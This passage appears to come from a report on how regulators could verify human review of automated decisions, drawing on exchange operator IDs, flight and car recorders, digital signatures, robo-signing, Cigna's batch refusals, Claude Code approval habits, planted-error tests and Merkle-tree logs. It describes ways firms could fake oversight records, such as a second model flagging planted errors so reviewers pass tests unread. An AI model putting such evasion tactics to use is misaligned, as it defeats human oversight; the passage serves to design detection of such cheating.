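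These trading records are a fairly weak test for the lenders' purposes. Exchange rules allow both manual and automated trading, so a firm usually gains little by mislabeling its trades, and many wrong tags are probably mistakes. If a lender's label determined whether its competitor kept 20 reviewers, the lender would be much more tempted to falsify it.

### An algorithm that nobody is watching

Suppose a trader starts an algorithm in the afternoon and goes home while it trades overnight. The tag correctly marks its orders as automated. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) also requires each order message to carry the identifier of the person or team monitoring the algorithm at that time. If a colleague takes over at 11 p.m., the colleague's identifier must replace the trader's. If the trader claims to monitor the algorithm all night, she must be able to show on request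 that she has an effective means of doing so.

Some exchanges are less strict. At the Cboe Futures Exchange, one identifier may be enough for a team that monitors a strategy across different shifts, according to Trading Technologies' *CFE ATS Operator ID FAQ*. A record with a shared identifier would not show which team member was on duty at a given time.

CME's rule provides no identifier for an unattended algorithm, so a firm can keep sending the absent trader's identifier, and the record will look the same as if she were at her desk. CME could look for implausible patterns, such as one person's identifier on orders at every hour for a week. It would have more trouble detecting that a trader who is present is only nominally watching 40 algorithms, because CME does not limit how many one person may oversee as long as she can monitor them effectively.

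The EU's fields identify the algorithm and the fields that CME lists identify the person watching it, but neither set identifies both. A regulator with both sets could count how many algorithms each person was supposed to watch at any given minute. That count would be closely related to the review-time bound.

A firm can label its orders accurately and still supervise its algorithms poorly. In October 2019 Marquette Trading Partners deployed an untested automated system that flooded the lean hog futures market with orders before it opened, a disruption that correct labels would not have prevented. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2021) records that a CME panel penalised the firm for failing in its duty to supervise employees and agents. Marquette neither admitted nor denied the violation.

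The EU also treats supervision as a separate duty. Its *General Organisational Requirements* for algorithmic trading require compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill function, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders in an emergency, or to be in contact at all times with the people who do. An exchange could test this by phoning the named operator at random hours and asking them to pause the algorithm. Even if a firm kept an employee on duty only to answer these calls, someone who could stop the algorithm would be available.

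### Decisions that never reach an exchange

Lenders could agree on clocks and identifiers fairly easily, and a law could set penalties. An independent record is much harder to provide, because people apply through the lender's own website and the lender writes the only log. A rejection letter proves that the lender made a decision, but the applicant can't tell whether a person or an algorithm made it, just as a seller on CME can't tell which one decided to buy.

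Many other decisions involve nobody outside the company making them, such as when an AI developer merges a change to its code or chooses its next experiment. These decisions also have no standard unit to count. A futures order has a product, a price and a quantity, but a research decision may emerge from a week of conversations between employees and several AI systems. Even in finance, the discussions that lead to a trade can go unrecorded, and US regulators have fined banks for doing business on messaging apps that the banks did not record.

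For loans, a regulator could imitate an exchange by making an offer binding only after an independent service had recorded it, along with the reviewer's identifier and the time the reviewer opened the case. A lender could still falsify the identifier and the time, but it could no longer make a binding offer without recording it. Refusals would be harder to capture, because a lender can refuse an application without registering anything.

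## Recorders in aircraft and cars, and the question of who was in control

An exchange receives every order on its market, but nobody outside an airliner can see whether the autopilot or the pilots are flying it. Aviation authorities therefore require large aircraft to carry recorders, which investigators examine after an accident. Some cars that can drive themselves now carry a similar device. These recorders are probably the closest equivalent to the log the lenders need, because they record when a machine was in control and when a person took over.

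### How flight recorders work

An airliner's flight data recorder, one of its two "black boxes", stores readings from the aircraft's instruments and controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, says in its guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* that new aircraft must monitor at least 88 parameters, such as altitude, airspeed and heading. Some recorders track more than 1,000 others, including the autopilot's mode. The federal list in *FDR/CVR Data Reporting* includes whether the autopilot was engaged, the inputs to the flight controls and the positions of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. If an aircraft's nose drops, investigators can check whether the autopilot was on and whether anyone was pulling back on the controls.

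The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation and radio calls, along with engine noise, alarms and the clicks of switches. Investigators use it to judge what the crew knew, how busy they were and whether something had distracted them.

Manufacturers usually install both boxes in the tail, where they are most likely to survive. The boxes can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, a fire of 1,100°C for half an hour and water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. An underwater beacon sends a signal for 30 days.

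Neither box reliably shows whether a silent pilot was watching the instruments. According to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the agency has long wanted cockpit cameras for this reason, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has not required them, citing privacy, security and cost.

### Recordings lost after a safe landing

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 soon after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely. The airline's manual required crews to cut power to the voice recorder after an accident, but the pilots did not. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had recorded over the flight by the time maintenance staff reached it. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) lists 22 investigations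 since October 2018 hampered by overwritten recordings. Ten concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it should not be.

A serious crash usually cuts power to the cockpit voice recorder, which preserves the recording, but after a near miss the aircraft often flies on and the recorder records over the evidence before anyone asks for it. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) requires airliners built since 16 May 2025 to keep 25 hours of sound, and the requirement will later extend to smaller aircraft that must carry a recorder. A separate law gives airlines until May 2030 to refit existing airliners. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, so technology and price no longer explain why a recorder would keep so little sound.

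A longer recording would not have revealed why the panel came loose. Boeing workers had opened it at the factory to repair rivets, and whoever opened it did not create the removal record that company rules required. Without that record, nobody inspected the panel after workers closed it with four bolts missing. No one on the door team on duty said they knew who had opened it. This was an off-log decision, meaning a decision that falls within a log's scope but is not recorded in it.

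### Why accident law limits blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets international standards for accident investigations. The sole aim of these investigations is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. The amendment history in *Annex 13*, published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, shows that states have repeatedly strengthened both the limits on disclosing recordings and the separation of investigations from legal proceedings.

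American law goes further in places. Congress prohibits the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. FAA rules bar the agency from using a voice recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recording, pilots and their unions objected that employers might misread or misuse private conversations, and some warned that crews would censor themselves. The FAA replied that its own limits would still apply, but acknowledged that it does not control what airlines do with recordings they hold.

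The lenders could not copy this arrangement in full, because a log that nobody may act on would deter neither lender. They could, however, protect the individual reviewer but not the company. A reviewer who admitted that she had skipped 50 cases would keep her job, while the regulator could still count those cases against her employer.

### The log inside a self-driving car

Accident investigators and courts often need to know whether a person or a system was driving. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision, initially at up to 60 km/h. It requires these cars to have a data storage system for automated driving, which records events rather than a continuous stream of readings.

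| Event | What the entry establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The system started driving | Whether the driver understood its limits |
| Takeover request | The system asked the driver to take over, and why (for example a planned exit, an unexpected event, an absent driver or a fault) | Whether the driver noticed |
| Override | The driver steered, or braked or accelerated while holding the wheel | Whether she meant to take over |
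| Deactivation | The system stopped driving, after an override or because the driver switched it off | Whether she was ready to drive |

The recorder also logs emergency manoeuvres, collisions and serious faults. It stores times only to the second, but it must preserve the order of events that fall within the same second.

The car also has to monitor the driver. It may treat her as available only if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn her and, within 15 seconds, ask her to take over. If she takes hold of the wheel in response, then before switching off, the system must check that she is attentive, for example by confirming that she is looking at the road. These checks are stricter than anything the AI Act requires of a lender, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something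 else.

UNECE also requires a working recorder before the system can be activated. A lender's software could similarly block decisions whenever its log was down, which would rule out an outage as an innocent explanation for missing records.

The UN working group's purpose is to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both system and driver (Doherty, 2021, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*). According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN officials accept that the data can also help settle liability, but this is not its main goal. Britain's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, requires manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on data requirements for a broader UN regulation, which would also help monitor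 safety performance.

### Who was driving one second before the crash

An accurate log can still be misleading about who was in control. In June 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had hit stationary emergency vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. A record of who was in control at impact would therefore have shown the driver in control, though the driver could hardly have prevented the crash, since a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 29 metres in a second. NHTSA did not conclude that Tesla had designed the system to shift blame, and software may simply abort when it encounters something it cannot handle.

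NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, avoids this with a 30-second window. It counts an automated driving or driver-assistance system as engaged if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. The window dates from the original 2021 order, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*. Tesla's safety statistics use a shorter window, counting Autopilot as active if it was on within five seconds of impact.

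The 30-second rule determines which crashes a company must report, not who was responsible. It will include some crashes in which a driver had taken control 25 seconds earlier and made her own mistake. Reporting too many crashes seems better than reporting too few, because an investigator can discard an irrelevant report but may never learn of a crash that went unreported. A lender could similarly label a decision as automated if the model recommended it and a reviewer approved it within a few seconds.

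Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one under the original order. These include crashes that kill someone, send anyone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. A crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow also counts, but only if the car has an automated driving system rather than driver assistance. Companies that report late or falsely can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

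Rivals can see much of this information. A company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, its written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, but not whether the system was engaged. But the labels are imperfect. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash data page that companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa.

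### When the company under investigation holds the record

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone. His foot on the accelerator overrode the automatic speed control while Autopilot continued to steer, so he and the system shared control of the car.

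Evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla* indicated that the car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. An expert for the plaintiffs found evidence on the car's computer that Tesla had received it, and the company then located its copy. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything on purpose. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The award covered the whole case, so it is unclear how much of it, if any, was for the missing data.

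The car had made the record, but the plaintiffs depended on their opponent to produce it, and an opponent could withhold it. The same risk would apply to a lender's log unless the lender gave someone else a copy as it recorded each decision. The risk would be greater with recorders in weapons, because a state would hold the recorders itself.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of this, but its first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Company staff played the video to several regulators, but according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, internet problems sometimes prevented officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and staff did not point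 it out.

Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, and California's utilities regulator imposed a further $112,500. These sums were small for a company that had spent billions, and losing its permit hurt it much more. California suspended Cruise's driverless operations within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A ban on automated lending could likewise hurt the lenders much more than a fine for a false log.

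### Remote helpers and disengagements

A robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat can send a request for help to a remote worker when it reaches a blocked road or a confusing sign. Waymo, the largest American operator, stresses that its workers give advice while the car continues to drive itself. In February 2026 it told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles.

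That is one worker for roughly 43 cars. If the whole fleet were on the road and each worker helped one car at a time, at most 2.3 percent of the cars could be receiving help at once. The actual share could be lower, since the workers may be idle for most of their shifts. The review-time bound can be calculated here because Waymo disclosed both the number of people on duty and the size of its fleet. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time.

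How often the cars ask for help would be more informative, but none of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose it. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to let emergency workers speak to a remote human operator through a device in the car. Police can use the device to check that someone answers, but not to find out how many other cars that person is looking after.

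California has also collected disengagement reports for about a decade. Companies that test self-driving cars must count how often the system failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists often rank the companies by test miles per disengagement, but a company can easily improve that ratio without making its cars better. It can test on quiet roads, leave out takeovers it judges merely cautious, or tell its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Waiting longer also makes testing more dangerous.

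Remote advice does not normally count as a disengagement, so a company could replace test drivers with remote workers and report fewer interventions. Tesla has reported no autonomous test miles for years because it classifies its Full Self-Driving software as driver assistance. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed to replace the disengagement count with reports on particular system failures, which companies would find harder to reduce by choosing when a driver takes over.

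### Lapses that cause no accident

In October 2009 the two pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis on autopilot while using their laptops. They were out of radio contact for more than an hour, then turned back and landed safely. The voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of audio, so it had erased the audio from the lapse. Investigators learned of the lapse because controllers had noticed that the plane was in the wrong place. If the pilots had looked up ten minutes before they were due to descend, probably nobody would have examined the voice recorder or the flight data recorder.

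A lender that removes its reviewers would resemble that uneventful flight. Suppose it dismisses one of its 20 reviewers each month. If a proper review takes three minutes, the share of loans that people can review falls by 1.2 percentage points a month, from 24 percent to zero. Nothing happens on any one day that would prompt an investigator to open the log. When a bad loan attracts attention, the log may show that no one reviewed it, but the lender can reply that a reviewer would probably have approved it too. One bad loan among 10,000 a day proves almost nothing, so it is unlikely to justify the months of work that investigators can spend on a single crash.

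Many airlines routinely analyse recorder data from ordinary flights, without waiting for an accident, to find risky habits such as approaching the runway too fast. A regulator could similarly pick a random hour of the lender's log each week and compare the number of decisions with the staff on duty. After ten months of dismissals, the regulator would find that the lender had half the reviewers it had promised, even if no borrower had complained.

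## Signed human approvals and reviewers who approve without reading

A regulator that checks a random hour of a lender's log has to trust the names in it, because the lender's own software wrote them. Each reviewer could sign her approvals with a secret key that the lender cannot copy, which would make it much harder to attach her name to loan files that nobody opened. Signing does little to stop a reviewer from approving loans without reading the files, and some of the worst known cases of rubber-stamping involved genuine signatures.

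### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. If someone changes a loan in the file from €12,000 to €13,000, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A regulator that holds only the hash can therefore check years later whether the lender has produced the original file.

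A digital signature ties a hash to a person's key. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Her device calculates the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce a new one. Digital identity documents rely on such signatures to show who issued them and whether anyone has altered them, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*.

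### Building one approval

A lender could build a signed approval as follows:

1. Its software puts the application, the model version, the recommendation and the contents of the reviewer's screen into one record, and calculates the hash.
2. A server outside the lender, perhaps the regulator's, supplies a random number that it will never issue again.
3. The reviewer's hardware key, a device about the size of a USB stick, asks for a touch and a PIN or fingerprint. It then signs the hash together with the one-time number.
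4. An outside timestamping service adds the time and its own signature, and only then does the lender send out the decision.
5. A verifier later recalculates the hash, checks both signatures, confirms that nobody has used the number before, and looks up whether the key belongs to someone on the staff roster.

The one-time number proves that the reviewer signed after the server issued it, and the timestamp proves that she signed before the stated time. The lender therefore can't produce a month of approvals on the night before an inspection.

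Most of the parts already exist. WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets people log in to websites with hardware keys or keys stored on their phones. According to W3C's *Web Authentication*, the website's server sends a challenge and the device returns digitally signed data. The challenge is normally a random number, but a lender could make it a hash of the loan record and the one-time number. The signed data also contains two flags. "User presence" means somebody touched the device, and "user verification" means the device checked a PIN, fingerprint or face.

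W3C (2025) describes the reply as proving the presence and consent of the user who registered the key. That description is fair for a login but too strong for a loan approval. Corbado, a company that sells login software, explains in *WebAuthn user verification and user presence* that user presence does not establish who touched the device, and that the device checks the PIN or fingerprint itself and sends the server only the result. A colleague who knows the PIN would therefore pass the check.

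Software can also imitate a hardware key and set both flags with nobody present. Browser developers use such virtual keys for testing. The usual defence is a manufacturer's attestation that the device is a genuine model, which the server checks when the reviewer registers her key.

Another software company, StrongKey, describes a setting that would let one touch authorize several approvals within a chosen number of seconds. The company warns that the user may no longer be there when the later approvals go through, and notes that WebAuthn does not currently implement the setting. A lender that wrote its own signing software could set the period to a whole shift, so a verifier would want to see the configuration as well as the signatures.

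### Approving a purchase or approving a rule

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for purchases that AI agents make for people. If the shopper is present, the merchant signs the exact basket and price, and the shopper signs a cart mandate to approve them. If the shopper wants the agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

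A reviewer's signature on one loan is equivalent to a cart mandate. If the head of credit instead signs a rule in January letting the model grant any loan under €5,000, that is equivalent to an intent mandate, and the model might make a million decisions under it by December. The lender could truthfully claim that a person had authorised every one of them. Its log should therefore record whether a person approved each loan or only the rule, much as the payment mandate does for purchases. Relying on that label would still mean trusting the software that set it.

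### Signatures that must stay valid for years

A lender that grants a 30-year mortgage in 2027 may have to prove in 2050 that somebody reviewed it, and the reviewer's digital signature may no longer be good evidence by then. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in standard use. The computer's owner could calculate the reviewer's private key from her public key and forge her signature.

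Encrypted messages are already at risk because an adversary can store them now and read them later, whereas the risk to signatures is that someone forges them after the fact. In 2040 a lender could create approvals dated 2027 for loans that nobody reviewed. It could also dismiss a genuine but embarrassing approval as someone else's forgery.

FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that the American standards agency NIST published two quantum-resistant replacements in August 2024, with ML-DSA as the main signature method and SLH-DSA as a backup based on different mathematics. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies on hash functions.

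On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased versions of its Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-DSA that is theoretically faster than earlier attacks, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic calls ML-DSA one of the strongest methods available but says the results lower its long-term confidence in the family of lattices that ML-DSA uses, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The attack does not affect SLH-DSA.

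Two days later the US government urged everyone to hurry. In a joint statement, the White House's cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the signals intelligence agency NSA judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. In a separate announcement the same day, the NSA (2026) described "a significant threat", but it was counting quantum computers as well as the new discoveries. Eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the guidance in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

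The lender's best course is probably to sign each new approval with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger has to break both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the cryptographers' panel similarly encouraged combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and using systems that let an organisation quickly replace any one method. Storage is no obstacle, since signatures from the strongest version of ML-DSA, ML-DSA-87, take 4,627 bytes each, or about 46 megabytes for 10,000 approvals a day. The NSA requires that version for national security systems, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* notes.

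Changing the signing method does not protect approvals that reviewers have already signed. The lender has to get an outside service to timestamp the old records again with a new method while the old one is still secure. It could also give the regulator a single hash of each year's approvals. If the lender forged an old approval in 2040, the records for that approval's year would no longer match their hash. Either way, the lender will have to do this again before the new method fails.

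Another problem is that the security components built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, as the NSA warns. Some hardware keys accept no updates by design. Replacing signing chips sealed inside thousands of vehicles would cost far more than replacing 20 reviewers' keys, so buyers should ask before ordering whether the devices can be updated.

No lender has to meet the government's main deadlines. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, led to a requirement that federal agencies use quantum-resistant signatures on their most important systems by the end of 2031, a year after the deadline for encryption keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for everything else, according to Biometric Update.

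### Bybit and the unseen transaction

Attackers rarely try to break the cryptography behind signatures. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only if several people signed with separate hardware devices. The thieves had tampered with the web software that staff used to prepare transfers. The signers, including Bybit's chief executive, saw a routine transfer on their screens and approved it, but their devices produced valid signatures for a different transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

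Even with several people signing with real keys and a great deal of money at stake, there was no guarantee that anyone knew what they were approving. If the device that holds the key has its own screen, it can show the essential facts in plain words, such as "Lend €12,000 to A. Martin, model recommends yes". WebAuthn has no such display in general use. An early version of the standard included an option to show a transaction's text on the device, but W3C later removed it.

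The lenders also control what their reviewers' screens show, whereas at Bybit an outsider falsified the display. A lender could show a reviewer a one-line summary and have her sign a record stating that she saw the whole file. To rule this out, a verifier would have to inspect the screen software or supply it.

| Claim about an approval | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's key signed this record, and nobody has changed it since | Proof, if nobody can copy the key or break the method |
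| Somebody was at the device | Good evidence, if the key is genuine hardware |
| It was the reviewer | Some evidence, unless she has shared her PIN |
| Her screen showed what she signed | None |
| She understood the case | None |
| She had enough time | None from one signature, but many together set a limit |
| She could have refused | None |

Signatures are more useful in bulk than individually. If one reviewer's key signs 300 approvals in an hour, she spent an average of at most 12 seconds on each. This is the review-time bound applied to one person, so the lender can't loosen it by exaggerating its headcount.

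### Robo-signing

In many American states, a bank must go to court to foreclose on a home, and one of its employees must swear to the facts of the debt. Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, he testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, and that he signed affidavits without checking the attached evidence or appearing before the notary who certified them. At that rate, he would have had about one minute for each document even if he did nothing else all day. In 2010 a Wells Fargo employee testified that she signed up to 500 foreclosure papers a day.

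GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, employees signed other people's names. Its former president pleaded guilty in 2012 over a scheme that involved more than a million documents. Hardware keys would have made that fraud much harder, since an employee would have needed the named person's device and PIN. They would not have prevented the problem with Stephan's affidavits, because he signed those himself. A homeowner's lawyer exposed him by questioning him under oath about what he did before signing. A regulator could ask any reviewer the same question.

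### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American insurers generally need a doctor's decision before refusing a claim on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compared each diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

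At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. If a proper review takes five minutes, the doctors spent only enough time to review 0.4 percent of the claims. Five minutes may be too long for a simple mismatch between two codes, but even at 30 seconds each, the doctors could have reviewed only 4 percent. Cigna rejected ProPublica's account. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that it does not deny anyone care because the check happens after treatment.

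### Permission requests from coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents make similar approvals all day. An agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and the programmer clicks yes or no. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of these requests. Many of those approvals must be sensible, because the programmer asked for the work, so the rate alone doesn't show how many are careless.

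Many users stop answering approval requests. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that newcomers let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. A verifier who only counted approvals would probably overstate the loss of oversight.

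Reviewers may do better if they are asked for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic said that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer, where it can do little damage, had cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use. The lenders could similarly stop claiming that people review all 10,000 loans and instead promise a real review of 2,000.

### Timers, reasons and refusal rates

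The simplest remedy is to disable the approve button for a minimum time, say three minutes. A reviewer can defeat this by opening ten cases in ten windows and running the timers at once. If the software allows only one open case at a time, the lender's 20 reviewers can record at most 2,400 approvals a day, but they can still look at their phones until the button is enabled. Monitoring their eyes, as self-driving cars do with drivers, would catch some of those who look away, but it would be intrusive in an office, and people can look at a page without reading it.

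The lender could also make each reviewer write down why she agreed. Written reasons used to be good evidence that she had read the file, because invented ones took effort and tended to repeat. A language model can now write 120 different and plausible reasons in a minute, one for every case in a reviewer's day. A verifier would learn more by choosing five of her cases the next morning, giving her the files and asking her to explain her decisions in person. The lender might coach her, but it would not know which five cases to prepare her for.

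Verifiers need to compare the refusal rate with the model's error rate. Suppose independent experts recheck a random sample of the model's recommendations and find 3 percent wrong, which implies about 300 errors a day. If reviewers overrule the model only five times a day, they catch at most 1.7 percent of its errors. The lender could make the refusal rate look right by telling reviewers to overrule 300 recommendations a day at random, but only about nine of those would be wrong. The verifier should therefore also check whether the refusals match the experts' findings. This takes expert time, and experts disagree about borderline loans.

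### Planted errors

A more direct test is to plant recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Their X-ray software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices.

Suppose a regulator plants 30 errors among a lender's applications and the reviewers catch all of them. If their true catch rate is c, the chance of this result is c³⁰. The regulator can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate at which the chance would be below 5 percent:

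c³⁰ = 0.05, so c = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that their true catch rate is at least 90.5 percent. If they miss one, that lower limit falls to about 85 percent. To establish a rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence, the regulator would need to plant 299 errors, and the reviewers would have to catch them all.

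The test also lets the regulator detect, without staff rosters, a lender whose staff review only some of its loan applications. If staff look at 24 percent of applications and the model decides the rest, the chance that they catch three randomly placed errors in a row is about 1.4 percent.

The result applies to the team as a whole, not to each reviewer. If one reviewer in 20 approves everything unread and the others never miss an error, the team still has a 21 percent chance of catching all 30 planted errors. The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A lender that designs its own test will choose easy errors, such as an applicant aged 140, so the regulator should plant copies of mistakes the model has made.

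Reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A week of testing with many planted errors could therefore make reviewers look better than they normally are. Planting a few errors at a steady rate avoids this and probably keeps reviewers more alert.

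Lenders have several ways to cheat. Staff can warn each other about a suspicious file, or a manager can spot the invented applicants because they have no credit history. The hardest trick to detect may be a second model that reads every case first and marks the likely errors for the reviewer to reject. The team would score well even if no reviewer read anything. The lender might be making good decisions, but it would be breaking its promise to its rival. The regulator could limit this by having some reviewers work through test cases on the regulator's computers, where the second model is not available.

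Planted errors can also provide some evidence of whether a reviewer is able to refuse a loan. The regulator can plant a few large, profitable loans that ought to be refused, then check both the reviewer's decision and what the lender finally does. If the reviewer refuses a loan and her manager approves it an hour later, her authority is only formal. The regulator would have to cancel the planted loan before any money moved.

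If the regulator inserts the errors into the review queue, it tests only the loans that the lender chose to send there. By submitting applications from invented customers through the public website, it can also test whether those cases reach a reviewer.

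## Proving that a log leaves nothing out

Applications from invented people can reveal that a lender handles some loans outside the review queue. The lender may also leave those loans out of its log, for example because they come through car dealers whose own software sends out the answers. Suppose one day's log lists 9,000 decisions, all accurate and signed by the reviewers who made them. The log has integrity because nobody has altered its entries, but it lacks completeness if the lender also decided 1,600 car loans that day and didn't log them.

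*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the same two problems for data centres. A verifier has to check that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A cheat only has to beat one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check.

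### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Cryptography can largely ensure a log's integrity. Signatures protect individual approvals, but a lender could still delete one that became embarrassing. A tamper-evident log links its entries so that a verifier can detect later changes and deletions.

The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

```
h1 = hash(loan 1)
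h2 = hash(h1, loan 2)
h3 = hash(h2, loan 3)
```

If the regulator holds h3, the lender can't change or remove loan 1 without changing all three hashes. But to confirm that loan 1 is in the chain, the regulator has to recalculate every later link, and this lender adds more than three million links a year.

A Merkle tree makes the check much cheaper. Software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries, which could be seven loans:

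```
               root
             /      \
           k          l
         /   \       /  \
        g     h     i    \
       / \   / \   / \    \
      a   b c   d e   f    j
loan: 1   2 3   4 5   6    7
```

To prove that loan 4 is in the log, the lender sends the hashes c, g and l, which form an inclusion proof. The regulator hashes the loan record to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If this root matches the one the regulator already holds, the log contains the loan. For 9,000 loans, the proof needs at most 14 hashes.

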